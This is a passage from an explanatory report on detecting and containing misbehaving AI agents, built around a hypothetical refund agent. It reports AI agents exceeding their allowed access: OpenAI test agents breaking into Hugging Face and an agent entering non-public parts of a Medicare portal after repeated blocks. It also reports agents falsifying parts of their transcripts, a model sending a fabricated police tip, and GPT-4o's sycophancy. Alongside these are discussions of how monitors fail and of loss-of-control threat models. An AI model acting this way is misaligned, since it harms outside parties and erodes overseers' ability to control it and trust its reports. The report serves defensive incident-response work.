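OpenAI also says that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The drop could well reflect better behaviour, but if the program that raised the flags relied partly on reasoning traces, some of the drop could also come from traces that reveal less.

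A retailer that moved from Sol to Astra would thus get a model that its developer considers better behaved but harder to read. Any runbook step that uses a trace should name the model version on which it was last tested. The runbook's author should also find out whether the vendor supplies the full trace, since some vendors give customers only a summary.

### Test prompts, replays and readings from inside the model

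The engineer can use test prompts instead of waiting for the next bad refund. She can send invented conversations to a test copy of the agent, with payments disabled, and count the errors. She can also run the same conversations with two versions of the system prompt. Suppose 300 conversations produce no unrequested refunds with Thursday's prompt and six with Friday's. If the two prompts were equally prone to the fault, the chance that all six would occur with Friday's prompt is one in 64. This result would be good evidence that the edit contributed, although Friday's prompt might cause trouble only in combination with something else, such as a particular order note.

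A clean result is less informative. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and published research. Using real conversations from the incident makes the model less likely to detect the test.

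Interpretability research tries to explain the numbers inside a model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers, partly by finding internal features that stood for concepts and following how they influenced one another. They could explain the model's behavior satisfactorily for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of human work. This is too slow for Sunday evening, but it could help an investigation in the following weeks.

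A *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers, is faster because it gives a score while the model runs. It is the closest thing an AI system has to a gauge. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested probes for deception on a version of Meta's Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. A probe learns from examples, and a new kind of misbehaviour may not produce the same pattern. The retailer could not build a probe for a rented model anyway, because that requires access to the model's internals.

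### How much an alert tells the responder

A monitor combines some of these signs and raises an alert. How seriously the engineer should take the alert depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common real trouble is.

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 of the refund agent's runs, and the agent went out of bounds in 1 per cent of them. The monitor catches 90 per cent of these bad runs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alerts from the 100 bad runs and 198 false ones from the 9,900 good runs, so 90 of the 288 alerts, or about 31 per cent, are real. Most of the alerts are false, even though the monitor sounds accurate, because good runs far outnumber bad ones.

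A second monitor can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that both monitors have the same overall error rates.

| Result | Bad runs | Good runs | Chance of real trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor alerts | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Both alert, and their errors are independent | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both alert, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 99 | 45% |
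| Both alert, and the second repeats all of the first one's errors | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| The first alerts, and an independent second does not | 9 | 194 | 4% |

Two language models that read the same reasoning trace could easily make the same errors, since the same passage may mislead both. The retailer would probably do better to pair one such model with a simple program that compares refunds with customer requests. The program doesn't read the trace, so a strange but harmless sentence there can't trigger both.

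The engineer also needs to estimate how common bad runs are, and on an ordinary day she has little basis for doing so. If the true share were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a run flagged by the first monitor would have only a 4 per cent chance of being bad. During an incident the share may be much higher. If 20 per cent of the past hour's runs were bad, the chance would be 92 per cent. An alert that could wait until Monday in a normal week may need immediate attention when the payment provider has already reported a surge. The probability at which she should act depends on the consequences of each possible action.

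### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 25 August, a wrong setting caused occasional stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third fault appeared the same week, when engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed. This exposed a bug that could drop the most likely word from consideration.

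On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misdirected requests peaked at only 0.18 per cent. Users who reached a wrong server were likely to reach it again with their next message, so some had persistent trouble while others saw none. The complaints therefore contradicted one another and suggested no single cause.

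Anthropic's usual tests did not show the problem, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final answer may miss them. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. The third fault was especially hard to pin down because it came and went depending on what operations ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

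When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to link reports to recent changes. A chart of complaints by model, platform and hour, next to a list of changes, might have helped, because the faults affected different models on different dates. The stray text, for example, appeared in the two Opus models only from 25 to 28 August. The same kind of chart would help the refund engineer, who otherwise might not notice that unrequested refunds began two hours before Friday's edit.

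Engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. Fixes for all three faults went out between 2 and 18 September, about six weeks after the first fault began.

Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes between 4 March and 16 April affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. In the most confusing case, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. Users saw the model forget things and choose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic thinks the same bug caused this by forcing the system to process text again.

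At first, neither the staff's use of Claude Code nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions. Another of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the harm only when they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The refund engineer may face a similar problem if the retailer's staff use a newer test version of the agent than its customers do.

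### Who noticed what in the Hugging Face incident

Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for a series of signs that the two companies noticed before anyone put them together.

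| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a server that supplied software to the agents | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July |
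| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in | It did not know which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the announcement | As a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Responders linked them to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face |
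| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident |

The early alerts were easy to explain because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave somewhat like an intruder. Responders correctly traced the first alert, which was for a scan, to such a test, but they still did not know whether the agents were staying within it. The crew at Three Mile Island reasoned similarly when they blamed a hot drain pipe on a small leak they already knew about.

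Some information also failed to reach the people who needed it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how important the messaging was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

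*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, while Hugging Face knew which credentials it had lost and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company could have identified the agents' owner as quickly from its own records alone. An early step in a runbook for agents with internet access could be to search the agent's files for other companies' keys and call those companies, without waiting to establish what the agent did.

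### Reconstructing it afterwards

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs the agents had left in an environment where they ran code, and matched these with its own platform's logs. The company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in some 6,280 groups. Its investigators needed AI models to process so much material, but the commercial models they tried first refused to analyse real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face recommends having such a model checked and ready before an incident. Running it in-house also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company.

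At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

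The records were good but incomplete. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, and that search could easily miss agents that had behaved in some other way. A later set included every transcript with signs that an agent had used the main message board. To check how much of the activity its transcripts covered, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity, but only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because most transcripts had gaps. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

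A retailer could use the same check on a smaller scale. The engineer would pick 100 refunds at random from the payment provider's record and look for each in the agent's log. If she found only 80, she would know not to rely on the log as a complete record.

The transcripts had no exact time for each action, so METR estimated the times and tested its method on 20 that OpenAI could retrieve. It also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR expects that others remain. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

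Some conclusions about the agents' aims changed as people read more. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, METR, which could draw on reasoning traces, concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The traces also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their task before they joined in. Hugging Face did not know any of this when it cut the agents off on 13 July.

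METR acknowledges in an article by The Decoder that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A responder could divide the work the same way on the first evening. She needs to know quickly which keys the agent used and whether it is still running, but she can leave the question of why it acted to people with more time and better access.

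### The delay over the Medicare portal

The AI Incident Database entry *Services Australia* describes a case from 18 June 2026 involving an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent reportedly entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the service had repeatedly blocked it. Australian officials said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

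Mitiga's chief operating officer counted 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia. If that count began on 18 June, the notice came around 10 September. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to find the access and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the time to find it, but the time to report it depends on who has the authority to call a foreign government and how certain they must be first.

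The agent's output may have given no reason for concern. A report on medicine spending can be accurate and useful even if some of its figures come from files that the agent should not have opened. A reviewer who checked only the report could miss this, just as an engineer who tested only whether the refund agent wrote polite messages could miss other problems with its behavior.

The blocked requests were a more promising sign. They should have appeared in the tool-call log, if OpenAI kept one for that task, and in the portal's records. Ordinary research agents often run into blocked pages, so one refusal means little. It is less common for a site to refuse several requests and then accept one, and a simple program can find that pattern. The portal's staff could have looked for it too, without knowing that the visitor was an AI agent.

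### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

At Fukushima, someone could in principle have caught the false gauge because physics connects the readings. The instruments showed water covering the fuel, high radiation and rising pressure. These did not fit together, so at least one reading or the crew's understanding of the plant had to be wrong. No compact set of laws connects the signs from a language model in this way. A sensible reasoning trace and a senseless refund can both be genuine, and the engineer can't tell from the mismatch which one to distrust.

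For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to checking readings against physical laws is comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's record. Each completed refund in the provider's record should match a successful call in the log, and vice versa. If a refund has no matching call, either the log is incomplete or something else is using the key. The engineer can find this out without interpreting the model.

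A model's behaviour also varies between runs. Reactor instruments have random errors too, but taking another reading does not change the water level. If 300 test conversations produce no fault, and they resemble real ones, the engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 1 per cent. For an agent that handles 5,000 conversations a day, that still allows for up to 50 faults a day.

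A model's account of its own behavior may be wrong, as a gauge may be, but it also depends on how the operator words the question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, in which they add the ones and carry the one. Their analysis of its internal calculation showed instead that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Anyone who knew arithmetic would have accepted the model's explanation, because it was a reasonable description of how people add. An agent's explanation of a bad refund may likewise be plausible but unrelated to what happened.

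Models are easier to study than reactors in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and run it thousands of times under controlled conditions. But this helps only if investigators can use the copy. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage, so METR's team could read what its agents had written but could not run the model.

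## Choosing how to contain an incident before its cause is known

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done, but the retailer's engineer has only a few minutes to act. She doesn't yet know whether the cause is a planted order note, a misread policy or a bad prompt edit. She can still make a reasonable choice if someone has worked out in advance what each containment action stops, what its downsides are and whether she can undo it.

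### The actions, from narrow to broad

The entries below are rough estimates for an agent like the retailer's. They assume that the control already exists and that the engineer has permission to use it.

| Action | Speed | Can she undo it? | What keeps running | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input, such as an order note or a customer's account | Minutes, once she has found the input | Yes, at once | The whole agent, including any fault that other inputs trigger | The input itself, if she deletes it instead of hiding it |
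| Disable a tool, such as "issue refund" | Seconds to minutes | Yes, at once | Chat, order look-up and every other tool | Little, if she notes the old settings |
| Revoke a credential, such as the payment key | Minutes, though queued payments may still go out | Only by issuing and installing a new key | Everything that doesn't use the key | None |
| Require human approval for each payment | Minutes if the harness supports it, otherwise days | Yes, at once | The whole service, more slowly | None, and the reviewers' decisions add to the record |
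| Roll back the prompt or the model | Minutes for a prompt, a day or more for some models | Usually, if she kept the newer version | The whole service, with the older version's faults | The faulty configuration and the state of any sessions that restart |
| Stop the agent | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but restarting may take hours | Only what staff can do by hand | Unsaved memory and the state of half-finished tasks |

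The order is approximate. If the retailer's website uses the same payment key as the agent, revoking the key may disrupt more of the business than stopping the agent would.

Blocking an order note helps only if that note is causing the refunds, and restoring Thursday's prompt helps only if Friday's edit is causing them. The other four actions limit the refunds whatever their cause, so they belong at the start of a symptom-based runbook.

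Model developers have a similar range of options, which Tech Policy Press (2024) describes in its account of a toolkit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer can block suspected users, limit how often people use the model, switch off particular capabilities, restrict its permitted uses or, as a last resort, withdraw it. A frequency limit would suit the refund agent too, since a cap of 20 refunds an hour would allow the usual 14 or so and slow the losses while she investigates. The toolkit does little for the developer of an open-weight model, because other people run their own copies, but a company that deploys such a model still controls the model's tools and keys.

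Broad actions can themselves cause damage. Saul warns in his workshop slides, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, that killing an agent can corrupt data in the systems it was updating, rolling back a model can break services that depend on it, and isolating a database of documents can take down the live service. He has seen containment cause more damage than the attacker, though the slides give no figures. For example, the refund agent might mark an order as refunded before sending the money. If the engineer stops it between the two steps, the customer's record shows a payment that never arrived, so someone has to look for half-finished refunds afterwards.

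Human approval avoids many of these problems but works only when there are few actions to approve. According to BeyondTrust research reported by Lebanon24, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands in four weeks, in response to some 132,000 requests from users. A person approving nearly ten commands for every user request would probably soon stop reading them. A reviewer could manage the retailer's 14 refunds an hour, as long as the harness requires approval only when money is about to be sent.

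### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI contained a fault in ChatGPT in two stages, before it could fully explain the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

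OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

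The prompt change was quick but only partly effective. It gave users some protection during the day it took to roll back the faulty model. OpenAI believes the prompt change removed much of the harm, but it published no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much the change helped. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

OpenAI could roll back the update without a diagnosis because it knew which update had preceded the change and still had the earlier model. On 2 May the company still offered only an early assessment of the cause. Several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. The retailer's engineer has less reason to trust a rollback because she doesn't yet know whether the trouble began before or after Friday's edit.

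OpenAI could have acted sooner. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but test scores and a small trial with users looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. If it had set a trigger beforehand, such as a certain rise in complaints about flattery, it might have changed the prompt on Saturday.

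### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

Security teams often contain an intrusion by disconnecting the affected computer. As participants in NIST's workshop warned, this may not contain an agent. An agent's ability to act depends less on the computer it runs on than on the services that accept its credentials.

Suppose the refund agent runs on one cloud server, and the engineer disconnects that server. Earlier that evening, the agent had passed a list of 400 refunds and its payment key to a batch program on another server, to clear a backlog. The payment provider checks whether each request carries a valid key, not which server sent it, so the refunds continue. Disconnecting the server has also shut down the customer chat and may have cut off the engineer's access to the agent's logs. Revoking the key at the payment provider would have stopped the batch program's refunds as well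 as the agent's, even if she didn't know the batch program existed.

Revocation also has gaps, because an access token may keep working for a while after its issuer cancels it. Some services check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. A contributor to TechRadar from Mitiga recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential with a limited scope. The short lifetime reduces how long a cancelled token can keep working, and separate credentials let the engineer cut off one agent without disabling the website.

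She may not be able to revoke every key herself. Lebanon24 reports that in October 2026 the coding service OpenCode told 1.4 per cent of users of its hosted service that outsiders might have obtained the keys they had stored there for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars to $1,700 in a single night. Shutting down OpenCode's servers would not have stopped the stolen keys from working. Only the companies that issued them could cancel them, at the request of account holders who might not know about the leak. The report is a second-hand account of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures.

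The runbook therefore needs a list of every credential the agent can use, with where to revoke it and who depends on it. Saul finds that these keys and service accounts are often missing from the inventories that responders use. He wants each one to have a tested revocation procedure and a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. BeyondTrust's expert suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can identify all the credentials a given agent could use.

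### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting

After 140 strange refunds, the engineer can be almost certain that something is wrong. On an ordinary day she may have only one alert, from a monitor whose alerts are real about 31 per cent of the time, and she has to decide whether to investigate for an hour before restricting anything.

Suppose the retailer sells laptops and cameras. At about $1,430 each, 140 unwanted refunds an hour would cost it about $200,000 an hour. Removing the agent's payment access for an hour costs $4,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, and prevents 90 per cent of the harm. Stopping the agent for an hour costs $20,000 and prevents all of it.

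The engineer should act when the probability of real trouble times the harm averted exceeds the cost of acting. At 31.25 per cent, the figure before rounding, removing payment access averts an expected $56,250 for $4,000. A full stop averts an expected $62,500 for $20,000. Both actions are better than waiting, so she needs a way to choose between them. She can add the cost of each action to the harm she would still expect after taking it:

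expected cost = C + p × H × (1 − a)

C is the cost of the action, p the probability that the problem is real, H the harm if nobody acts, and a the share of that harm the action prevents. The best choice has the lowest total.

| Chance of real trouble | Wait an hour | Remove payment access | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| 4% | $8,000 | $4,800 | $20,000 |
| 31% | $62,500 | $10,250 | $20,000 |
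| 95% | $190,000 | $23,000 | $20,000 |

Removing payment access is the best choice when the probability of trouble is between about 2.2 and 80 per cent. Waiting is better below that range, and a full stop is better above it. Because the range is so wide, the engineer can choose to remove payment access without a precise estimate, as long as she judges that trouble is neither very unlikely nor very likely.

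She can also revoke the key, watch the payment provider's record for five minutes and stop the agent if the refunds continue, whereas the calculation assumes that she chooses once and then does nothing for an hour. Suppose the 90 per cent means that revoking the key stops the losses completely in nine faults out of ten and does nothing in the tenth. Even if she is certain the fault is real, the expected cost of this sequence is about $7,700, compared with $20,000 for stopping the agent at once. That is $4,000 for the restriction, plus a one-in-ten chance of losing about $16,700 in five minutes and then paying $20,000 for the stop. This is a good reason to start with a narrow action when its result is quickly visible, but a weak one when the remaining harm would be invisible, such as an agent quietly copying customer records.

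The 90 per cent figure is the least reliable, because it depends on what the agent will do after it loses access. If the agent has other routes and the restriction averts only half of the harm, the expected cost of removing payment access at 31 per cent rises to $35,250, and the full stop becomes the best option above 16 per cent. The engineer can't get the figure from a log, and she has few past incidents to estimate it from. A runbook's author could test whether the agent looks for another route when its payment tool is disabled, although a model may behave differently in a test.

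An average also obscures irreversible harm. A 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $200,000, but the $20 million loss might bankrupt the retailer. The retailer can ask customers to return money, but it can't make people forget a leaked order history. TechRadar cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that this went undetected for 72 days. Stopping the agent afterwards can't fully undo the effects of such a message.

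For harm of this kind, a fixed limit is safer than a calculation. The retailer could decide to cut off the agent's access to customer records at the first credible sign that it is sending them outside the company, whatever the estimated probability. But stopping an agent can also cause permanent harm, for instance if it passes urgent messages to a hospital's staff and nobody else is reading them. Whoever writes a runbook has to consider this for each service.

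The retailer would also get the wrong answer if it counted only its own losses. PocketOS's customers and Hugging Face were both harmed by agents they did not operate, and an operator that leaves harm to others out of H will wait too long to contain an incident.

### An illustrative runbook for the refund agent

The runbook below illustrates how these choices could fit on one page. Its thresholds and names are invented, and nobody has tested it. The responder does only one step from memory, revoking the payment key, and then opens the page.

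**ILLUSTRATION: Refunds without matching requests**

Start here if any one of these is true:

- The payment provider's record shows 20 refunds without matching requests in ten minutes, or 30 in an hour.
- The program that compares refunds with requests has stopped reporting.
- Three customers in an hour report refunds they did not ask for.

| Step | Do this and look for the result | If this does not work |
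|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the payment provider's console shows the key "refund-agent" as revoked. | Revoke it now. If you can't log in, phone the provider and ask it to block the agent's refunds. |
| 2 | Write down when you first learned of the problem. Phone the incident commander. | If nobody answers within five minutes, continue. You may order a stop yourself. |
| 3 | Start copying the agent's memory, prompt and logs to the incident folder. | Continue with step 4. Never delay a stop to finish a copy. |
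| 4 | Watch the provider's record. From five minutes after you revoked the key, every refund should match a request. | Go to step 9. |
| 5 | Ask the support team to pay the refunds that customers are owed. | Post the delay notice in the chat. |
| 6 | Search the agent's files and logs for keys. You should find only those on the agent's list. | Revoke each extra key, or phone the company that issued it. |
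| 7 | Answer the questions in the next table. Repeat every ten minutes. | Deal with any red first, then any orange, from the top down. |
| 8 | Ask a colleague to look for the cause while you watch the record. | If nobody is free, leave the cause for later. |
| 9 | Only if another step sends you here: end all the agent's sessions and pass the chat queue to the support team. No new tool calls should appear. | Phone the company that hosts the agent. Revoke all the agent's remaining keys. |

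| Safety function | First question | If no | Second question | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions bounded | Since five minutes after you revoked the key, has every refund matched a request? | Red: step 9 | Has the agent tried only the keys on its list? | Orange: step 6 |
| Ability to stop intact | Can you end one test session from the console? | Red: phone the host and revoke all the agent's keys | Can you reach the incident commander? | Yellow: use your own authority |
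| Monitoring intact | Has the provider's record updated in the last five minutes? | Red: step 9, then phone the provider for a count | Is the comparison program reporting? | Orange: compare refunds with requests by hand |
| Evidence preserved | Is the harness still recording tool calls? | Orange: export the provider's record and the server logs | Can you open the copies from step 3? | Yellow: copy again before anyone clears the memory |
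| Essential service maintained | Can a customer reach a person within 15 minutes? | Orange: call in more support staff | Is the support team paying the refunds that customers are owed? | Yellow: post the delay notice |

Two yes answers make a function green.

Responders should leave this runbook when no unmatched refund has gone out for an hour, no function is red or orange, and the incident commander has taken over. They should not give the agent a new payment key. If the provider's record shows someone outside the company using the old key, they should switch to the runbook for stolen credentials.

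Suppose the engineer revokes the key at 7.05 p.m. and the provider's console confirms it. At 7.12 another refund goes out without a request, because the agent has found a second payment key in a configuration file. The first safety function turns red, so she stops the agent. She still doesn't know about the second key, and the cause of the refunds could be the order note, the prompt edit or something else.

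The five safety functions follow the format of nuclear status trees, but no physical law guarantees that the list is complete. If the agent had started giving customers store credit instead, the credit would not have appeared in the payment provider's record, and the first function would have stayed green. The author should therefore go through every tool that can give a customer something of value and add a question for each.

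The functions can also conflict. Stopping the agent limits its actions but leaves customers waiting, and it may erase unsaved memory. The illustration puts essential service last because a delayed refund rarely injures anyone. For an agent that sorts urgent messages in a hospital, the author would probably put essential service first and have staff ready to take over before the agent was stopped. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends standardising these fallback arrangements, which the on-call engineer would struggle to organise on a Sunday evening.

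### Who may order a stop, and when a program should do it

At $200,000 an hour, spending 15 minutes trying to reach an executive costs $50,000, more than twice the cost of a full stop. That is the main argument for letting the person on call decide. She also sees the signs first. But she may not know what else depends on the agent, and someone pretending to be her manager could pressure her into stopping it or leaving it on.

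Saul recommends assigning authority by the effect on the business rather than by technical severity alone. At the retailer, the engineer could remove payment access on her own, because that costs only $4,000 an hour. The incident commander would normally order a $20,000 stop, but the engineer could order it if the commander didn't answer within five minutes. The rule should be in writing, along with a promise that nobody will punish her for a stop that later proves unnecessary. Without that promise, she may well keep calling her manager while the retailer loses money.

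A pre-authorised trigger, such as the retailer's 20 unmatched refunds in ten minutes, goes further because the company makes the decision before the incident. But a fixed number can be badly chosen. Sunday's fault only just reaches the threshold, because it produces about 23 refunds every ten minutes, including a few that customers did request. A slightly slower fault, at 19 every ten minutes, would never reach it and would cost about $163,000 an hour. The illustrative runbook therefore also has an hourly threshold. Thresholds also need adjusting before busy periods, when late matches between refunds and requests could set them off.

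Some faults, such as the nine-second PocketOS deletion, happen too fast for a person to stop, which is the main argument for the automatic shutdown that the US practices recommend. Automation makes the most sense where the harm is quick and the restriction causes little disruption. Even an automatic stop might come too late for a database deletion, so the harness should hold the command until a person approves it.

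False alarms are the main argument against automatic shutdown. Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, and each is checked by the monitor whose alerts are correct 31 per cent of the time. It would raise about 144 alerts a day, 99 of them false. If every alert removed payment access for an hour, the agent would almost never have access, at a cost of up to $96,000 a day. If each alert instead held only the refund in question until someone had spent five minutes checking it, reviewing all 144 would cost about $360 a day at $30 an hour.

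Real incidents may be much rarer than this example assumes. According to Lebanon24, an AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless runs would have interrupted about 2,800 of those evaluations to catch at most six incidents. The laboratory may have missed some incidents, and agents may fail more often in deployment than in evaluations. But staff who see hundreds of false alarms are likely to raise the threshold or switch off the automatic response.

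An attacker can also exploit an automatic stop. Someone who learned the retailer's threshold could trip it on purpose to close the refund service during a sale, or stay just below it. For much more serious incidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automated circuit-breakers when the loss of control is accidental and graduated escalation when it is adversarial. The distinction makes sense, although the responder may not know which case she faces. For the refund agent, a program could safely take the less disruptive actions, such as holding a payment or suspending the refund tool, while a person decided on the full stop unless the monitors had failed.

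### Incidents beyond one organisation's control

All of this assumes that the retailer can still stop the agent, or can phone someone who can. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if that is no longer true. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

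They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate one. They consider ordinary security measures, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly not enough. Containment may fail altogether if a system gains significant control over computers, money or other resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, define who escalates an incident and to whom, and practise regularly. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control.

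The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) grades severity up to Level 5, at which control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures don't work and few containment options remain. The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually in most cases, which would give responders time to act at the lower levels. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Responders need a trigger that comes before either threshold, while they still have options and can prevent the harm. It has to be a sign that someone can observe, such as an agent running on computers its operator does not control.

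Gruetzemacher also distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first case, responders can still contain the system and neutralise the threat. In the second, the only useful work is to limit beforehand what an AI system could attack. A runbook is therefore no help in the second case, except perhaps to direct responders to stop trying to recover the system and instead protect what it might reach.

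These proposals rest mostly on analysis and expert judgement, since no incident on this scale has tested them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. This ranking reflects their opinions rather than measured results. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services.

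A small organisation can at least state in its runbook when it needs outside help. In the illustrative runbook, that is when the ability to stop the agent is rated red. The engineer phones the host, revokes every key she can and calls the companies that issued the rest. If tool calls continue after that, she has no controls of her own left, so the same page needs to list phone numbers for the model's developer and the national cybersecurity agency.

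## Deciding when it is safe to restart

The engineer stopped the refund agent soon after 7.12 p.m. By 8.15, the payment provider has recorded no unmatched refunds for an hour, the chat queue is long, and her manager wants the agent back. She can learn almost nothing about the fault from that hour, because a stopped agent sends no refunds whatever is wrong with it.

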